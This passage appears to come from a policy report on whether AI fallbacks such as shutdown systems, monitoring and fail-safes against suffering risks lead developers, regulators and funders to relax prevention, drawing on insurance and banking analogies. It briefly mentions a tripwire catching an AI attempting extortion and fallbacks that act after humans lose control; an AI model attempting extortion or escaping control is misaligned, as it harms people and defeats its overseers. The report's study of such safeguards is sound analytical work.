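A developer might give harm to others 2% of the weight it gives its own losses. It would then count a failure as a loss of 300, made up of its own 100 and 2% of the 10,000 in harm to others. The added risk raises its expected loss by 15, so it stays cautious. If a fallback cuts the harm to others to 1,000, a failure counts as a loss of only 120 and the added risk raises the expected loss by only 6, so the developer switches to the bold release.

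The chance of failure doubles, but total expected harm still falls from 505 to 110. Without the switch, it would have fallen to 55, so the offset is 12%. In this example, only developers that give others between 1% and 10% of the weight they give themselves change their choice. Those that care less were already taking the risk, and those that care more stay cautious even with the fallback.

A weaker fallback could increase expected harm. Suppose the developer gives harm to others a weight of 1.5% and the fallback reduces that harm only to 6,000. The developer again switches to the bold release, but total expected harm now rises from 505 to 610, also by this report's own calculations. Concern for others therefore doesn't guarantee a small offset, especially if the fallback leaves much of the harm in place.

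*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether AI researchers care about this kind of harm. It reports a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. In one part, respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years later and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel.

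Some respondents then read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely. Others read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. The table shows how many supported the project.

| Information about safeguards | AI researchers in support | US adults in support |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 54% | 42% |
| The company has no safeguards | 22% | 21% |
| The company has safeguards | 56% | 48% |

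The researchers' support fell by more than half when they read that there were no safeguards, even though only the AI would feel any pain. Many of them apparently care about harm they wouldn't suffer themselves, at least when a survey draws their attention to it. That weakens the argument that developers won't change what they do if the worst outcomes become less bad.

Respondents who read that there were safeguards were much more supportive than those who read that there were none, but their support didn't differ significantly from that of respondents who read nothing about safeguards. A safeguard might therefore reassure people who already worry about AI suffering without making the project more attractive to everyone else.

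The survey measured support for an imaginary project, so it can't show whether a company would release something riskier or cut its testing. The project's safeguards made suffering less likely, whereas many of Gloor's measures would take effect only after humans had lost control. Greater support could also be a sensible response to a project that would cause less suffering.

### When opponents and regulators relax

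Even if developers don't change what they do, other people might stop restraining them. The same survey is the best available evidence about people who oppose an AI system because it might cause suffering. Among US adults, 60% of those who read that there were no safeguards opposed the project, compared with 30% of those who read that there were some. Among AI researchers, the figures were 56% and 18%.

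Some opponents have reasons that a fallback against suffering wouldn't address. In another part of the survey, 59% of US adults agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. Someone who opposes a system because it might kill everyone has no reason to start supporting it just because it would cause less suffering afterwards.

The effect also depends on how likely the opponents were to succeed. Suppose they had a 20% chance of blocking the cautious release in the first table. Without a fallback, expected harm would be 404. With a fallback that cut the harm to others to 1,000, expected harm would be 44 if they kept up their opposition and 55 if they gave up. By this report's calculation, giving up would offset only about 3% of the fallback's reduction in expected harm. But if the opponents had been certain to block the release and gave up because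 of the fallback, expected harm would rise from zero to 55.

Regulators could relax too. Guest and colleagues warn that work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) might create a "false sense of security" and lead governments to abandon other precautions, such as requiring a licence to develop the most advanced systems. This is an argument rather than a finding, but research on environmental policy offers some support for it.

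Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies can avoid strict laws by regulating themselves. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, they found that even modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tough government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. AI companies that jointly adopted a fallback might similarly weaken demand for laws that would have required more prevention.

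If a fallback made AI seem less dangerous, public support for regulating it might fall. Surveys are consistent with this but don't establish it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the link between trusting AI companies and supporting strong regulation was no longer significant once the analysis included perceived risk. But neither survey tested a fallback, and people who worry about AI may differ from others in many ways.

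A fallback against s-risks might not reassure most voters or officials. A minister worried about cyberattacks or unemployment has little reason to relax because an AI has a backup goal. The greater danger may be that people mistake a very limited fallback for a general safety guarantee. "Fail-safe" sounds as though nothing terrible can happen, whereas Gloor means only that the AI would cause less suffering if humans lost control. He writes that a failure softened in this way "might be the end of the world".

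### Where money and talent go

Funders and researchers could also weaken prevention by shifting money and time to fallbacks. This can happen before a fallback exists and without anyone feeling safer. If a researcher spends a year designing backup goals instead of looking for ways to keep AI under control, prevention loses a year's work.

Nobody seems to have measured how much money or talent has moved in this way. Gloor wanted some people to work on the worst outcomes while others kept aiming for the best, and Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work alongside fail-safe measures. But the number of skilled researchers is limited, so people who support both kinds of work may still have to choose between them.

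Work on making AI failures less severe would take less away from prevention when it serves both purposes. A tripwire that catches an AI attempting extortion could also reveal that the AI is dangerous in other ways. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* also suggests using capable AI systems to search for situations in which a new system might cause an s-risk, and developers could use similar methods to look for other failures.

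Public funding for fallbacks against s-risks may also displace less company spending than public funding for other safety work. Guest and colleagues point out that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, so outside funding for alignment work that mainly improves usefulness may just replace what companies would have spent. Companies have much less commercial reason to prevent suffering that would begin after they were destroyed.

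In the first table, the fallback that protects others would still reduce expected harm unless the loss of prevention work made failures more than about nine times as likely.

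## How can a fallback be designed so that it does not invite more risk?

Insurers, central banks and town planners have long tried to protect people without making them careless. Most of their designs either make people pay for more of the losses they cause or limit how much risk they can take. Making people pay reduces moral hazard but does little about risk compensation, whereas a limit can address both.

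### Sharing the loss

A deductible is the part of a loss that the insured person pays before the insurer pays anything. A driver who has to pay the first $500 of any repair still has a reason to drive carefully.

In Israel, many employers provide car insurance as a benefit, so the driver doesn't choose the coverage. Weisburd (2015) used this in *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* to estimate how drivers respond when accidents cost them less. Each $100 reduction in what an accident costs the driver raised the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the average rate of 16.3%.

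These figures came from an insurer, though, and drivers are more likely to report a scrape if someone else will pay for it. *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023) avoided this problem by using phone sensors to record how often drivers for a ride-hailing company held their phones while driving. The drivers used their phones as much as before when changes in state rules made their insurance less generous. A single text message warning heavy users about the habit cut their phone use by a third on the first day and by 15% after a month. The message also mentioned that passengers' complaints could lead to suspension, but phone use fell even when no passenger was in the car.

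People may therefore need to notice a risk before a deductible can make them more careful. An AI company's finance department will notice a $1 billion deductible, but the engineer who decides to skip a test may not think about it and won't have to pay it.

Suppose a government fund compensates the victims of AI failures, but the developer has to pay the first $1 billion and 20% of the rest. By this report's calculation, a developer worth $10 billion would run out of money once the damage reached $46 billion. Any further damage would cost it nothing, so the deductible works best for failures that are far from catastrophic.

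Insurers can also charge riskier customers more. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American car insurer that offered to monitor customers' driving and adjust their premiums to match. Drivers who accepted became about 30% safer while monitored. But few drivers signed up without a large discount, and NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* reports that monitored drivers made more claims once the monitoring ended.

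An AI insurer could similarly ask to see a developer's test results and incident logs, and raise the premium before a risky release. It would have to keep checking these records, since a developer might test carefully only until it got a lower premium. And if a fallback reduced the likely claims, a fair insurer would lower the premium, which would again make risky releases cheaper.

### Making a rescue expensive

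In *Lombard Street* (1873), the English journalist Walter Bagehot gave two rules for a central bank in a panic. It should lend only at "a very high rate of interest", and lend freely to anyone who can offer good security, meaning assets it could sell if the borrower didn't repay. The high rate discourages banks from borrowing when they don't need to. The security requirement probably does more to prevent recklessness, because a bank full of bad loans has no good security to offer and gets no help.

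The Bank of England learned the value of lending freely in the panic of 1825. At first it lent as little as possible, and one politician thought the country had come within a day of going back to barter. Then it lent "by every possible means", and the panic ended. After 1847, the Bank's exposure to default fell as its emergency lending grew, so a rescuer can lend generously without being reckless.

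A government could run an emergency team that helps any AI developer contain a dangerous system, and charge far more than the help costs. But a developer facing a huge bill might first spend a few hours trying to fix the problem alone. Bagehot's second rule is even harder to apply. A central bank can refuse to help a badly run bank, whose owners and lenders then take most of the loss. If the emergency team refused to help a badly run AI company, the system would go on harming everyone else. So the team has to help first, and the government has to charge the developer later, whether or not it asked for help.

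After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments adopted "bail-in" rules, which make a failing bank's shareholders and some of its lenders take losses before taxpayers do. This gives those lenders a reason to watch what the bank does. Giuliana (2022), in *Fluctuating bail-in expectations and effects on market discipline*, measured how strongly investors in the European Union expected a bail-in by comparing each bank's bonds that were exposed to one with those that weren't. Banks where this expectation rose most took less risk and added capital equal to about a third of the international minimum, though raising money also became more expensive for them.

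Other evidence is more mixed. Cutura found that investors demanded only 0.1 percentage points more interest on European bonds exposed to bail-in. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* found that banks that had stood to gain from bailouts cut their risk after the EU set up a shared system for handling failing banks, but not after a related directive. Perhaps banks respond only when they believe someone will enforce the rule.

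The case of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse shows why people might doubt that authorities will use the standard procedure when a bank fails. When UBS took over the bank in March 2023, the Swiss regulator imposed losses on investors who held bonds designed for such an emergency, but spared shareholders from losing everything. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2023), an international body, concluded that the authorities could have used the standard procedure but preferred another solution.

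In October 2025, a court overturned the losses on the bonds. In *The Swiss Job Undone*, Martino, Perotti and Vos (2026) explain that Credit Suisse had written the bond contracts to let the regulator act in fewer situations than Swiss law required, and the regulator hadn't made the bank change them. They blame legal doubts for much of the regulator's delay, and expect the ruling to make other regulators hesitate too. The bond case was still pending in October 2026 (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026), but that month Switzerland's highest court allowed the government to cancel bonuses for the bank's former senior managers (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

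An AI version of bail-in would wipe out a developer's shareholders, and then its lenders, before the public paid for a disaster. It would need a clear trigger that the developer did not help write. Even then, a government might hesitate to use it if hospitals and banks relied on the developer's models. Lenders also watch for risks that could bankrupt the company, but those are only some of the risks to the public.

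### Limiting the risk itself

A town can build a levee and still ban houses on the land behind it. If the river rose over the levee, farms would flood, but far fewer people would die. In Florida, the safety requirements attached to federal flood insurance may have steered building away from the coast.

The AI equivalent is to restrict where people can use a system, however good the fallback is. For example, a regulator could allow an AI agent to draft repair schedules for a power grid but not to control the grid. This is harder to enforce than a building ban because an inspector might not notice that a company had connected an agent to its control room, whereas anyone can see an illegal housing estate. Years without an accident would also make the restriction look unnecessary.

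Trammell suggests a broader version, a policy that both improves safety and caps capability. A fixed cap, like the maximum capability in his model, keeps the whole benefit of better safeguards but gives developers less reason to build them. A cap that rises whenever safeguards improve, as in Amodei's proposal, gives developers that reason but lets them offset some of the benefit by building more capable systems. Either kind of cap depends on tests that can measure how capable a system is, including after users add tools to it.

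Regulators can also set a minimum standard of prevention that developers must meet regardless of what fallbacks exist. This deals with crowding out as well, because a developer can't cut its testing below the minimum when someone else builds an emergency response.

The standard can backfire if it leaves out the general developer. In a simulation by Laufer and colleagues with one general developer and three specialist firms, a standard for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. In their simpler model, a wider range of standards backfires when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue, so leaving a dominant AI company out of the rules would be especially risky.

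What the standard requires also matters. A bank's stock of cash is a fallback because it helps the bank survive a run. In a model by Santos and Suarez, requiring banks to hold such a stock can lead those that are unlikely to be important to the whole financial system to take weaker precautions against a crisis. Requiring every AI developer to have a shutdown system could similarly weaken prevention unless a separate rule protected it.

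### The same fallback with and without a rule

Suppose an AI company can release a new agent now or after six months of testing. Releasing it now would bring in $116 million, with a 4% chance of a serious failure. Waiting would bring in $100 million, with a 1% chance. A failure would cost the company $1 billion and the public another $1 billion, but a fallback would reduce each loss to $400 million. The table compares outcomes with and without a rule that caps each release's chance of failure at 1%. The figures are invented, and the results are this report's own calculation.

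| Situation | Company's choice | Chance of failure | Company's expected profit | Public's expected loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Test first | 1% | $90 million | $10 million | – |
| Fallback, no rule | Release now | 4% | $100 million | $16 million | 200% |
| Fallback and rule | Test first | 1% | $96 million | $4 million | 0% |

Without the fallback, releasing early would bring in an extra $16 million but add $30 million to the company's expected losses, so the company waits. The fallback reduces that added loss to $12 million, so the company skips the tests and releases early, which leaves the public worse off than if nobody had built the fallback. The rule removes the offset by preventing the company from choosing the riskier release. The company still earns $6 million more than it would without the fallback, so it has a reason to build one.

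A looser limit would also preserve some of the benefit if it stayed below 2.5%. This fallback leaves 40% of the damage, so by the break-even rule it reduces expected harm as long as failures become less than 2.5 times as likely.

A regulator could instead charge the company $600 million each time the fallback contained a failure, so that failures cost the company as much as before. The company would again test first. But the expected charge would be $6 million, equal to the company's entire gain from the fallback, so the company would have no financial reason to build it.

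The rule has to count every harmful act by the AI system as a failure, even if the fallback then undoes the damage. If it counted only permanent losses of data, for example, a restore tool would help the company meet the limit, and the company could let its agent delete files more often. The rule also needs to cover severity. A company that kept the probability of failure at 1% but released an agent able to do 2.5 times as much damage would cancel the fallback's whole benefit.

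The hardest part is measuring the probability of failure. If the regulator's tests can't distinguish a 1% chance of failure from a 4% chance, the company can release the agent early and claim to have followed the rule. Anthropic has had trouble judging when its own models become dangerous, and an outsider would probably find it harder. A regulator could instead require specific precautions, such as six months of testing. These are easier to check but may not keep the probability at the intended level.

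### Choosing fallbacks that are hard to exploit

People who build fallbacks can choose what to build, though they usually can't make rules for developers. Most of Trammell's advice about safety work in general also applies to fallbacks.

He recommends measures that developers will take a long time to exploit. The earlier fallback, for example, reduces expected harm by $5 million a year. If the developer's response cancels that benefit after three months, the total reduction is only $1.25 million, but if the response takes three years, the total is $15 million. A company can bring forward a release as soon as its own restore tool works, but it would probably take much longer to respond to a programme that trains electricity workers to run the grid by hand.

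He also prefers measures that protect systems due for release anyway over those that make it safer to release a system its developer is withholding. A tool that can undo file changes makes today's server agent safer. It doesn't help with a more powerful agent that can transfer money, so it gives the company little reason to release that agent.

This advice has a serious drawback, because the systems that developers withhold may be the ones that could cause a catastrophe. Trammell acknowledges other reasons to work on the most capable systems. For example, if many people are already making the next release safer, extra work on it may just replace some of theirs.

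His last recommendation is to prefer measures that developers don't overrate. Builders can help by publishing how often a fallback fails in tests. One reader of Trammell's post suggested telling people when a measure has achieved much less than they think. Evaluations that show a developer how dangerous its system is could have the same effect.

### Giving a fallback no weight

A developer could build a fallback and then ignore it when deciding whether to release a system. Its safety team would have to show that the system was safe enough even if the shutdown switch, the monitoring and the emergency plans all failed. If the developer kept to this, the fallback couldn't make a release look more acceptable, and the public would get the fallback's full benefit. The developer would also avoid relying on a fallback that didn't work.

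The developer may not need to ignore the fallback completely. By this report's calculation, the company in the example above releases early only if it counts more than about 78% of the fallback's benefit, so it would still run the tests if it counted half.

The policy would sometimes stop a developer from releasing something worthwhile. For example, a word processor that might delete a paragraph is still worth releasing if the user can press "undo". It makes sense to give full weight to a fallback that has worked thousands of times against small mistakes, and little or none to one that nobody can test against the failure it is meant to handle.

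Some measures, such as Anthropic's routing of flagged requests to a weaker model, are both prevention and fallback, and a developer in a hurry could label almost any measure prevention. An outside auditor could check these labels but would need the power to delay a release.

Developers might also build fewer fallbacks if, unlike Fable's safeguards, the fallbacks never helped them release anything. A company that bears little of the harm from a failure would gain almost nothing from a fallback it had to ignore when deciding what to release, so a government might have to require the fallback or pay for it.

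### Keeping a fallback quiet

Developers can't take more risk in response to a fallback they don't know about. Trammell mentions secrecy as an extreme way to avoid risk compensation, but thinks it will rarely work, because a developer has to know about a safety technique to use it. Secrecy is more practical when someone other than the developer controls the fallback. A government could stockpile vaccines or train a cyberattack response team without telling AI companies.

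Central banks have tried a milder approach called constructive ambiguity. They let banks know that a rescue is possible but not whether it will happen. In the earlier bank example, the owners gamble only if lenders think a rescue is more likely than not, so a policy of rescuing four in ten failing banks wouldn't tempt them. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* uses a more detailed model and finds that uncertainty about a rescue can lead a bank to hold more capital and cash than the minimum, unless these are too expensive.

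Ambiguity about whether a fallback will be used is harder to maintain when the fallback saves lives. No health minister would withhold vaccines during an outbreak to keep AI companies uncertain. Even in banking, ambiguity causes problems. Bagehot complained that nobody knew what the Bank of England would lend against in a panic, and thought this made panics more likely and more frightening. Enoch (1997), in a paper for the International Monetary Fund, warns that ambiguity can let officials put off dealing with a troubled bank.

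Secrecy would also make many fallbacks less effective. Hospital staff can't practise an emergency plan they have never heard of, and customers won't use a restore tool they don't know about. Outside experts can't look for flaws in a secret shutdown system, and other companies can't copy it. If people learned that a government hid its fallbacks, developers might also assume that it had better ones than it did, and take more risk as a result.

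Playing down a fallback in public is dishonest and has some of the same problems. If a safety team told managers that a shutdown system failed half the time when it actually failed one time in ten, the managers might delay a risky release, but they might also cancel the shutdown system as a waste of money. If they found out the truth, they would have good reason to doubt the team's next warning, even if it was accurate.

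Some secrecy is still reasonable. A government can hide the details of its cyber defences from attackers while publishing how well those defences did in tests. Enoch argues that officials should explain a rescue afterwards, whatever they kept vague beforehand, so that others can judge whether it was proper. An AI emergency team could likewise report what failed, what the fallback did and how much damage there would have been without it.
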